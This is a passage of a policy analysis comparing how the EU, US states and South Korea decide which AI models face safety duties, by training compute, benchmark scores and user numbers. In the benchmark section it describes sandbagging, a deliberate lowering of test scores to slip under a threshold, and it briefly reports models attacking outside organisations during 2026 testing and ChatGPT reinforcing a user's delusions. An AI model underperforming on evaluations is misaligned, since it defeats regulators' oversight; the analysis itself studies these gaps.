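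Maldonado's proposal avoids this by having Congress instruct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This would make the definition easier to keep current, but the Center would have to decide which tests count and how well a model must do on them. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests, or make little effort to find out what it can do.

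### South Korea: compute as one of several conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Parliament left the compute threshold to a presidential decree, so the government can change it without amending the Act. The decree sets it at 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute.

The safety duties apply only to a system that crosses the threshold, uses the most advanced AI technology, and poses risks that could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

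The operator of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

The Korean number therefore differs from both the EU's presumption and the American definition. Suppose a company trains a system with 2 × 10^26 operations, but better systems have been available for two years. In California, the company is a frontier developer. In the EU, it has to produce evidence to rebut the presumption. In South Korea, the system falls outside the safety duties if it no longer uses the most advanced technology. The Korean number works more like the turnover threshold in Britain's digital markets law, which excludes smaller companies but doesn't determine which larger ones are regulated.

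This should produce few false positives, but it gives up much of the certainty that a number can provide. A developer can calculate its compute, but whether its system counts as "most advanced" depends on what other companies have released, which can change at any time. The Korean safety duties also do not cover a dangerous system below 10^26 operations. The Act does have a separate category of "high-impact" AI for uses such as healthcare, hiring and lending, whatever the size of the model. This is closer to what Newsom wanted when he complained that SB 1047 ignored how people use AI.

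The decree uses different numbers to decide which foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea. A company that has no address or place of business in the country must appoint one if it meets any of these conditions:

- Its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (roughly 700 million dollars).
- Its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won (roughly 7 million dollars).
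- Its services had an average of at least 1 million daily users in South Korea during the last three months of the previous year.

A foreign chatbot company with 1.2 million daily users in South Korea would have to appoint a representative even if its model were far below the compute threshold. A foreign laboratory with a model above 10^26 operations would not need one if it had no Korean customers and little revenue.

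The thresholds for AI revenue and users are low compared with the 500 million dollars in American state laws or the 45 million users in the EU's digital laws, but appointing a representative costs much less than running a safety programme, and the ministry needs somebody to contact before it can enforce anything else. The maximum fine for failing to appoint one is 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large foreign company that ignored the requirement would therefore risk little more than damaging its relationship with the ministry.

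## How well training compute identifies risky AI models

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and the American and South Korean thresholds of 10^26 all depend on a link between how much computation a developer uses and how dangerous the resulting model is. In two 2024 papers that set out the main arguments about that link, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds and the computer scientist Sara Hooker criticised them. They wrote before OpenAI released o1, the first widely used "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Both sides' arguments can therefore be tested against later evidence.

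### The case for compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) start from scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's loss (roughly, its average error in predicting text) falls fairly predictably when developers train it with more compute. Models with a lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more harm if somebody misuses it. People also rely on it more heavily, so its failures matter more.

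The argument thus has three links, from compute to loss, from loss to capability, and from capability to risk. Heim and Koessler concede that all three are imperfect and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". If, for example, each link had a correlation of 0.8 and their errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8^3, or about 0.51. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

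The case for compute thresholds rests largely on practical advantages. A developer can estimate its compute before training starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Cloud companies can check how much compute a customer used without seeing its code or data. A developer that cuts compute to stay below a threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, whereas it could lower a benchmark score without making the model much less capable. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler put the price of 10^26 operations on rented chips at about 70 million dollars, so a threshold at that level would exclude universities and most start-ups.

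They conclude that compute should serve only as an initial filter. A developer that crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator and evaluate its model, and the results should determine which safeguards it needs. The cruder the proxy, the less the duties should cost and the more provisional they should be. The EU's rebuttable presumption and California's lighter duties fit this advice fairly well. Illinois requires audits without a right of rebuttal, which is harder to defend on these grounds.

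### Hooker's objection

According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments might regulate AI models in use, Hooker argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is neither stable nor monotonic. If so, a threshold that separates safe models from dangerous ones this year may fail to do so next year, and a model trained with more compute is sometimes less risky. Hooker also objected that thresholds don't account for what happens after training, when the same model can achieve more if it computes for longer.

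Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had neglected the limited role a threshold can play. But they cited her paper to support their view that compute is a crude proxy, and they acknowledged that larger models do worse on some tasks. Their main disagreement with her was about timing. Hooker warned that thresholds might soon become obsolete, while Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. They also thought that improvements made after the main training run were unlikely to let a model catch up with others trained on many times more compute.

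### How many models cross the thresholds

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, and it could not rule out that another 22 did too. The list dates from mid-2025, and Epoch had not updated it by late November 2026. Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch labels the Claude estimate speculative. It has since estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, and in September 2026 it still described that training run as the largest known.

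The 33 models came from 12 developers, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounting for 19 of them. The 33 include GPT-4, from 2023, and Inflection-2, whose developer reported its training compute as exactly 10^25 operations. Both are far less advanced than the leading models of 2026. Three others generate video, so they presumably pose different dangers from a model that can write software.

For later years there are only forecasts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models, meaning those that are state of the art, highly cited, widely used or otherwise historically important. The method has three steps:

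1. Estimate the largest training run of each year from the money invested in its computing cluster, the computing power each dollar buys, and the length of the run.
2. Spread the other models out below that run in the same pattern as in 2010–2024, adjusted for how many developers are likely to stay close to the leader.
3. Estimate how many notable models appear each year, draw that many from the distribution, and count those above the threshold.

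In the median scenario, the cluster for the largest training run costs 200 billion dollars by 2030, and the number of notable models grows by 18 percent a year. Investment levels off at 30 billion dollars in the conservative scenario and reaches about 1 trillion in the aggressive one.

| Models above 10^26 by the start of | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
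| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations will cover more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028.

Epoch's figures may be too low for the later years, because its database covers models near the frontier well but misses many smaller ones. When Epoch made the forecast, it knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 operations, of which only 156 were notable. By 2030, 10^26 will probably be as far below the frontier as 10^23 was at the time of the forecast, so the full count could be several times higher than forecast. Epoch also counts only new training runs, but the European Commission groups versions in much the same way. For example, Epoch treats DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by training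 V3 further.

Raising the threshold tenfold would help regulators only briefly. In Epoch's median scenario, models begin to exceed 10^27 FLOP about a year after they first exceed 10^26, and more than 100 exceed 10^27 by 2030.

These counts measure a regulator's workload, not the number of false positives. Most of the 235 models will fall well short of the frontier in 2030, but many may still be at least as capable as Grok 3, because developers will probably get more capability out of 10^26 operations by then than xAI did in 2025. A regulator might still be unable to examine all 235.

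### How efficiency lowers the compute a developer needs

Developers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data, so they need less compute to reach a given level of performance. How quickly this requirement falls is uncertain, and Epoch AI reports estimates of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which supports regulating AI through compute, warned that progress in hardware and software would make many such rules less effective.

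If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^26 operations falls after *t* years to

10^26 / *g*^*t*.

Suppose that training efficiency triples each year. Two years later, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using a ninth as many, or about 1.1 × 10^25. The new model would be just above the EU's threshold but far below the one in California's definition.

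| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.4 years |

At the fastest rate, the later model would also fall outside the EU's presumption. At the slowest rate, the EU would have almost four years to adjust its threshold.

Computing power also gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. If efficiency also triples each year, the training run that cost 70 million dollars would cost about 4 million two years later. Many more developers could then afford it, including some with no safety staff.

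The example probably overstates how quickly a typical developer catches up, because the estimates describe progress across the field and a company may keep its best methods secret for some time. The estimates also measure general performance, and the compute needed to train a dangerous skill could fall at a different rate. But even the lowest estimate implies that models below a fixed threshold will become steadily more capable, as Hooker feared. Heim and Koessler were right to distinguish efficiency gains, which developers pursue anyway, from deliberate evasion, but the effect for a regulator is much the same.

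The capability that a given amount of compute produces varies by developer as well as by year. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 used more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked efficiency improvements that its competitors had made.

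### Abilities that developers add after pre-training

Epoch AI also concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable and was released about five months later. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI getting better returns from improving a smaller model after pre-training than from pre-training a larger one. Much of the work after pre-training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely.

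Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations to train. If that is correct, GPT-5 fell below the American threshold, and a definition meant for frontier models excluded one of the most capable models of its time. The estimate could easily be wrong by enough to reverse this conclusion. The EU's threshold would very probably have covered GPT-5 in either case.

This evidence goes against Heim and Koessler's advice that regulators count only pre-training compute. They gave this advice partly because later training usually added about 1 percent to the total, and no more than about 14 percent for any large model they knew of. They also cited estimates that improvements from later training could be equivalent to as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Their advice made the count simpler, but following it now would leave out the computation responsible for much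 of the progress. The Commission's decision to include later training looks better, although the total can still understate its effect because it uses little compute. For example, a developer that gained the equivalent of a tenfold increase by adding 10 percent to its compute would move only slightly closer to the threshold.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, leaves a similar gap in both the EU's and California's rules.

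Training compute excludes inference compute, the computation a model uses to produce its answers. Ansari notes that the AI Act, President Biden's executive order and Britain's voluntary arrangements set no threshold for inference compute. Yet a user can improve a model's results by letting it reason for longer or by running it many times and keeping the best answer.

Suppose a model with 40 billion active parameters writes an answer of 1,000 tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 8 × 10^13 operations. Ten thousand attempts take 8 × 10^17, or about half an hour on a single H100 chip at 50 percent utilisation. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

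1 − 0.999^10,000,

which is more than 99.99 percent. The model's training compute has not changed.

Repeated attempts help only if somebody can tell which one succeeded. An attacker can check immediately whether a program breaks into a computer, but would find it much harder to pick out the one workable design for a biological weapon. Real attempts also tend to fail for the same reasons, so they are not independent. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cites results in which performance kept rising as inference compute grew 10,000-fold. But it warns that a model as capable as GPT-4 might make poor use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute, because developers need substantial research to get past the point where extra computation stops helping.

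Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

Legislators could add inference compute to the threshold, but its amount depends on the user. The same model might fall below the threshold when it answers a student's question and above it when a company runs it for a week on one problem, so the developer could not know in advance which duties applied. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests that a law might instead cover all systems above 10^26 and some above a lower training threshold. A lower threshold for models designed to reason at length would cover more of them, but almost every leading developer now builds such models, so the lower threshold might in effect replace the higher one.

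### Whether outsiders can check the figure

Heim and Koessler's claim that outsiders can verify compute has so far held only in principle. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU and the United States have relied on developers' own figures, without an independent technical check. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Software trained on such data has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to spread widely.

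The public can rarely check a model's training compute precisely. Only nine of the 33 estimates on Epoch AI's list count as high-precision. Where a developer published too little, Epoch often estimated compute from the model's benchmark scores, using models of known compute for comparison. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by an average factor of 2.2. The method put Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator relying on that estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

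An average error of 2.2 also partly supports Heim and Koessler. Benchmark scores and compute evidently move together quite closely among models of similar efficiency, or the method would do much worse. But Epoch excluded less efficient models from the comparison and did not apply the method to reasoning models, because reasoning models' scores may relate differently to training compute. The link therefore seems strong enough to rank models built at about the same time by similar methods, but much weaker across generations.

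Epoch derived some of its estimates of training compute from the models' capabilities, so those estimates cannot be used to show that compute predicts capability. As developers publish less about their training, independent researchers will find it harder to tell whether a compute threshold still identifies risky models.

### A threshold relative to the largest run

Heim and Koessler also discuss keeping the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. Epoch AI also uses a relative definition in its database, counting a model as "frontier" if it ranked among the top ten by training compute when it was released.

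A threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep the number of regulated models small. In Epoch AI's median scenario, 11 notable models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, compared with 3 in the conservative scenario and 56 in the aggressive one. By contrast, 235 models would have crossed a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP by then.

The main weakness of a relative threshold is that a model does not become safer when a rival trains a larger one. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If this continues, a relative threshold that starts at 10^26 operations will reach 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. If training efficiency also triples each year, a developer will by then need only 1.1 × 10^25 operations, less than 1/200 of the new threshold, to match a model that was on the original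 threshold. If models on the original threshold were dangerous enough to regulate, the new one would exempt many that are just as dangerous.

Some of these models would be freely available. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was about as capable as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so an ability that was tolerable in a closely supervised model may cause more harm in an open-weight one.

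A regulator that set the threshold at one tenth of the largest training run would also have to know the size of that run. The largest run known to Epoch, Grok 4, used 5 × 10^26 operations, which would put the threshold at 5 × 10^25. According to press reports, leading models now use about 10^27, which would put it at 10^26. If the largest run has grown fivefold a year since Grok 4 appeared in July 2025, it was about 5 × 10^27 by the end of 2026, and the threshold would be 5 × 10^26, ten times the figure based on Grok 4. Developers would have to report their compute to the regulator before anyone could calculate the threshold.

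One wasteful run could distort a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run. If a company spent 10^28 operations on a mediocre model, the threshold would rise to 10^27 and exempt a better model that a more efficient rival had trained with 9 × 10^26. A rule covering the ten models trained with the most compute is less sensitive to a single run, but one company could release several large models and push a competitor's out of the ten.

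Adjusting compute for efficiency avoids some of these problems. "Effective compute" is the amount a developer would have needed without the efficiency improvements made since some reference date. If efficiency triples each year, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations two years after that date has an effective compute of 2.7 × 10^26. With 1.8-fold yearly gains the figure is 9.7 × 10^25, and with 5.3-fold gains it is 8.4 × 10^26. Researchers disagree about the rate, so whether the model counts as above 10^26 could depend on which estimate is used. Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to use the measure for the time being, because nobody had standardised it and outsiders could rarely verify it.

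### A capability score from benchmarks

Regulators could also measure what a model can do. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, propose combining several benchmarks into one score. Their main example uses four:

- MMLU-Pro, which covers general knowledge
- GPQA-diamond, a set of very difficult science questions
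- MATH level 5, the hardest part of a mathematics test
- HumanEval, which tests programming.

They set the weights by principal component analysis. This method takes a table of many models' scores and finds the weighted combination that captures as much as possible of the difference between them. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the combination can serve as a measure of general ability. From a table of more than 30 models, they obtained

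score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25,

with each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1. The regulator then picks a reference model and uses its score as the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustration, which gave a threshold of 0.99.

Suppose a model gets 70 percent on MMLU-Pro, 50 percent on GPQA-diamond, 60 percent on MATH and 85 percent on HumanEval. Its score is about 1.27, so it has high-impact capabilities by this test. The score would be the same whether the developer had used 10^24 or 10^26 operations, so the test would still identify a capable model if efficiency gains, distillation or reinforcement learning had kept its training compute below a threshold.

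However, the developer could deliberately make the model do worse on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. If the same model got 41 percent on GPQA-diamond instead of 50, its score would fall to 0.97 and it would escape regulation. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect concern for reputation to discourage this, since customers look at the same benchmarks. They would also let the regulator repeat the tests and use its own result if that is substantially better. But concern for reputation would do little to discourage sandbagging if a company only uses the model internally.

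Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. The highest possible score is 4.90, and a model with 97 percent on every test already gets 4.60. Once all the leading models are in that range, the score can hardly distinguish between them. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought in 2025 that HumanEval might already have reached this point, and they recommend reviewing the benchmarks and threshold every six months. Epoch AI built its own composite index for a similar reason, and revised its method in November 2026. If a law used such an index, a revision could change a developer's duties even if its model had not changed.

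A single score can hide the abilities that matter most. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's general index with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. These gaps are small, and any sensible threshold would catch both models. A single score could be more misleading for a specialised model that knows a great deal about viruses and little about history. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that coding tests, for example, provide little information about biological abilities.

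High scores may also overstate what a model can do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index. A model can be dangerous without meeting that standard, but the result is a reason to treat a high score as grounds for investigation rather than a finding of risk.

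The score is also available too late to trigger duties that apply during training, such as protecting a model against theft, so compute is still the better trigger for those duties. Heim and Koessler would combine the two by testing the capabilities of models that have already crossed a compute threshold. This removes false positives but would miss an efficient model below the threshold, because nobody would test it.

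Regulators could catch such a model by letting either measure trigger further scrutiny. Testing every model in full would be expensive, so Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in stages. Models scoring below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark most developers already run, would need no further tests. The rest would take the science and mathematics tests, and only those that did well enough would move on to more expensive ones. The percentages are illustrative, and the first stage could still miss a dangerous specialised model. But staged testing would give the Commission evidence for designating capable models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, which the AI Act already allows it to do.

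## User numbers as a trigger for duties on AI developers

Legislators can base duties on how many people use a model, as well as on its training compute or benchmark scores, because a fault in a popular chatbot affects more people than the same fault in an obscure one. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT on this basis under the Digital Services Act (DSA), whose threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act also refers to user numbers, but only as criteria that the Commission weighs alongside others.

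### ChatGPT's user figures

OpenAI publishes EU figures only for ChatGPT's search function, which looks up current information on the web.

| Period ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, the third from Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*, and the fourth from Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. The latest comes from OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

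A six-month average understates the current number of users when a service is growing quickly. The average for ChatGPT search almost tripled between March and September 2025. If growth was steady, about 60 million people used the service in March 2025, although the published average was still below the threshold.

OpenAI published the figure of 120.4 million on 22 October 2025. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that officials were assessing it and that language models had to be analysed "case-by-case", according to GDN Online. They were still doing so when OpenAI reported 159 million in April 2026, according to *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026). The Commission designated ChatGPT ten months after the first figure above the threshold, compared with about two months for the first platforms designated under the DSA. ChatGPT's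 user number was clear enough, but the Commission first had to decide what kind of service ChatGPT was.

### Search engine or platform

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and returns results in any format, as Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* explains. An online platform, such as a social network, stores information that its users provide and shares it with the public at their request. ChatGPT can search the web or answer from what the model learned in training, and it writes new text in both cases.

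Joan Barata, a law professor, doubted that ChatGPT fitted any of the DSA's three basic categories, which cover services that transmit, temporarily cache or host information (Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*). Verfassungsblog (2026) argued that services should be classified by their function. It reasoned that chatbots are displacing traditional search, so excluding them because they write answers would leave much the same risks unregulated. OpenAI supports that premise with its claim that ChatGPT now receives about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google (Kantrowitz, *OpenAI*), though it is not obvious what counts as one query in a long conversation.

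*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argued that ChatGPT is both a search engine and a platform. Paying users can build "custom GPTs", versions of ChatGPT with added instructions and documents, and publish them for any registered user to find. This part of the service looks like a platform. But OpenAI has not said how many people use custom GPTs, so the published figures could not show that this part had 45 million users.

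The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and designated it as a search engine because it can search the web to respond to prompts. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok in X.

Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, sees an advantage in the search engine label. Platforms are generally not liable for what their users upload, and calling ChatGPT a platform might have implied that its answers were other people's content. This risk may be smaller than it seems, because on Lorente and Gardhouse's reading ChatGPT hosts only the prompts and custom GPTs that users supply, so a platform's protection would not obviously extend to the answers.

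The classification also affects which users count towards the threshold. OpenAI counts only users of the search function, while Lorente and Gardhouse would count everyone who uses ChatGPT, partly because ChatGPT starts searches automatically. By late 2025 both methods put ChatGPT above the 45 million threshold. In the six months to March 2025, when search averaged 41.3 million users, the choice of method could have determined whether ChatGPT met it.

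### What OpenAI has to do

The duties apply from January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will have to:

- assess systemic risks, including illegal content, harm to minors and to mental health, and effects on elections
- take reasonable and effective measures against those risks
- undergo an independent audit every year
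- give regulators and approved researchers access to data
- keep a public archive of the advertisements it shows in ChatGPT.

OpenAI must repeat the risk assessment every year and before it introduces any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* points out that this could be demanding for an AI company, because models and features change much faster than an ordinary website. Fines for breaches can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

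It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover. The DSA should apply when a user asks for the names of the candidates in a local election but, as Stan reports, may not apply when the user then discusses whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest that the assessment could cover both, because OpenAI must assess its search engine's "related systems" and the chat function is arguably one of them. The designation does not appear to separate search from chat. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, OpenAI has some room to choose what its first report covers.

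Vermeulen and Lemoine add that gatekeeper designation under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) no longer looks far-fetched, because the DMA also covers search engines. But its three-year requirement rules out the presumption of gatekeeper status for ChatGPT search before the end of 2027.

### The user criteria in the AI Act

The DSA regulates ChatGPT as a service. The AI Act regulates the models behind it, and its Annex XIII lists seven criteria for deciding whether to designate a model individually as posing systemic risk. Two of them concern users, as the text in Holistic AI's *Annex XIII* shows:

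- whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market due to its reach, which the Act presumes once the model "has been made available to" at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU
- the number of registered end users, for which the Act gives no figure.

The DMA also has a threshold of 10,000 business users, but it counts only businesses that use the platform. Under Annex XIII, access to the model may be enough. If a cloud company with 10,000 European business customers adds a model to its catalogue, the presumption might apply even if only 50 of them ever try it.

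A model that reaches 10,000 business users is presumed to meet only one of the seven criteria, and the Commission must weigh the others before it can designate the model. The presumption based on training compute is stronger, because it brings the duties unless the provider successfully rebuts it. A provider with 12,000 business users and a model below the compute threshold therefore has no safety duties until the Commission designates the model.

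The political deal on the Act in December 2023 already included the user criteria. Experts then expected only GPT-4 to cross the compute threshold, according to Fortune (2023). The user criteria gave the Commission a way to cover other models.

It is unclear whether the European Commission could designate a model as presenting systemic risk under the EU AI Act because of its reach alone. Under the Act's preamble, a model should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the market due to its reach. But Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider of a popular model without such capabilities could argue that the model falls outside this definition.

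### How the Joint Research Centre's study would measure reach

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) consider reach a legally feasible criterion and propose a way to measure it. They define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a given model, for example by typing a prompt. They exclude people who only read an article that the model wrote, because otherwise practically every internet user would count towards the reach of every major model.

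The study focuses on risks that exist only because many people use the same model, mainly risks from bias. A chatbot might argue against AI regulation whenever the subject comes up, repeat gender stereotypes in its stories, treat American customs as normal everywhere, or misinform people about climate change. Each conversation matters little. But a chatbot whose slant changes the mind of one user in a thousand would sway only 100 people across the EU if it had 100,000 users there. If it had 100 million, it would sway 100,000 people, which might affect a close vote.

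Röttger and colleagues distinguish risk from reach, which arises when people use a model normally, from risk from capability, such as a model's ability to help somebody build a biological weapon. Risk from capability could be catastrophic, but experts disagree about how likely it is, and it usually involves deliberate misuse. Risk from reach is less severe, but the researchers consider it almost certain that this kind of harm is already happening. They give hypothetical examples but no measurements, so the claim is plausible but the amount of harm is unknown.

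The companies that make a model available would report its users every month. The measure depends on how people gain access:

| Access | What the company counts | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface with registration | Registered users who send more than *N* requests to the model | Few errors, as most people have one account |
| Chat interface without registration | Internet (IP) addresses that send more than *N* requests | One person may use several addresses |
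| Programming access (API), through which other software sends requests | Account holders who send more than *N* requests | One account may serve many people |

*N* should be higher than 1, to leave out people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users.

The error in the last row can be very large. Suppose a developer has 3 million users on its own chatbot and 20,000 API customers, one of which runs a homework app with 2 million users. The developer's own records show 3.02 million users. If the homework company also reports its users, the total rises to 5.02 million. Some pupils may use both products and be counted twice, but double counting should have a negligible effect overall, according to the study.

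The proposal needs two thresholds. The first determines which companies must report. Röttger and colleagues think a plausible figure is in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. Regulators could later adjust it to cover, say, 90 percent of all use or the 100 largest providers. The second determines when a model's reach counts as a factor in its systemic risk, and they suggest a figure in the millions. They give no exact numbers because nobody knows how users are distributed across models, so reporting would start several months before regulators set the thresholds.

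Regulators could not avoid this by using public data. Downloads, online mentions and search trends indicate popularity, but they don't show how many Europeans used a model last month. Surveys fail because most people don't know which version of a model they are using.

That last problem also affects the proposal, because it counts users by model. If a chatbot divides its 60 million users equally among 20 versions, each version has 3 million and might stay below the trigger, even if all 20 have the same bias. Regulators could reduce the problem by grouping versions from one pre-training run, as the Commission does when it counts compute. The study also leaves open whether the AI Act allows anyone to require these monthly reports.

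### Dangerous models with few users

Four hypothetical models show how differently user numbers and compute select.

| Model | Monthly EU users | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 45 million users? | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular chatbot built on a small model | 60 million | 5 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Specialised model for designing viruses | 300 | 2 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Advanced model used only inside its developer | None outside the company | 10^27 | No | Yes |
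| Open-weight model | Unknown | 3 × 10^25 | Unknown | Yes |

A single user of the virus model could cause a disaster. The risk from a dangerous capability increases with the number of users. If one person in ten million would attempt a biological attack, a chatbot with 60 million users has about six such people among them, while a model with 300 users probably has none. But the number of users does not show whether a model has the dangerous capability.

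An internal model can do damage even if it has no customers. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside organisations during testing in 2026, so the number of public users would not have been a warning sign.

The proposal is harder to apply to open-weight models. Companies that host one for others can report their users, but anyone can also download it and run it privately. The study leaves out individuals who do this for their own use, because they are unlikely to add up to the millions that matter for its threshold. That is reasonable for bias, which does little harm at small scale, but it doesn't address misuse, since somebody planning an attack has good reason to run the model where nobody keeps records.

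User numbers also trigger duties late. ChatGPT search probably passed 45 million monthly users in early 2025, but the resulting duties begin in January 2027. In the meantime, OpenAI replaced the models behind it several times. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but nobody can know in advance how many people will use a new company's first chatbot.

The timing of a user threshold is less of a problem for an established service. When OpenAI puts a new model into ChatGPT, it can expect well over 100 million European users almost immediately. If the threshold is based on the service's users, the law can therefore require an assessment before the new model reaches them, which would not be possible if each model's users were counted separately, because the count would not be available until the first monthly report.

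### Harm from widely used models

Defenders of a user threshold can reply that a model doesn't need to be among the most capable to do serious harm. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X asked its chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children. Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Altering a photograph doesn't require a frontier model, and the number of images depended on how many people could use the tool and how easily they could share the results.

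The Grok case supports regulating widely used models, but it also shows that a threshold achieves little alone. X was already designated under the DSA and had produced three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. OpenAI could likewise question whether the DSA's duties cover ChatGPT's chat function.

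Conversations can also cause unintended harm. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a *New York Times* investigation in which ChatGPT reinforced a vulnerable man's delusions and encouraged him to stop taking prescribed medication. One case does not show how common such harm is, and a regulator would need the company's data to find out. The DSA's reporting duties have at least made some companies consider the problem. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Google's latest assessment added risks from people using AI to think about suicide and signs of unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

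### Which duties fit a user threshold

A user threshold suits duties to find and reduce harm from ordinary use. These include testing a chatbot for political and social bias, checking how it responds to children and to people in distress, and giving researchers data on what it tells users. Each duty brings more benefit as the number of users grows, but much of its cost stays the same. Testing for political bias costs about the same for a chatbot with 10,000 users as for one with 50 million, but correcting the bias in the larger one helps 5,000 times as many people.

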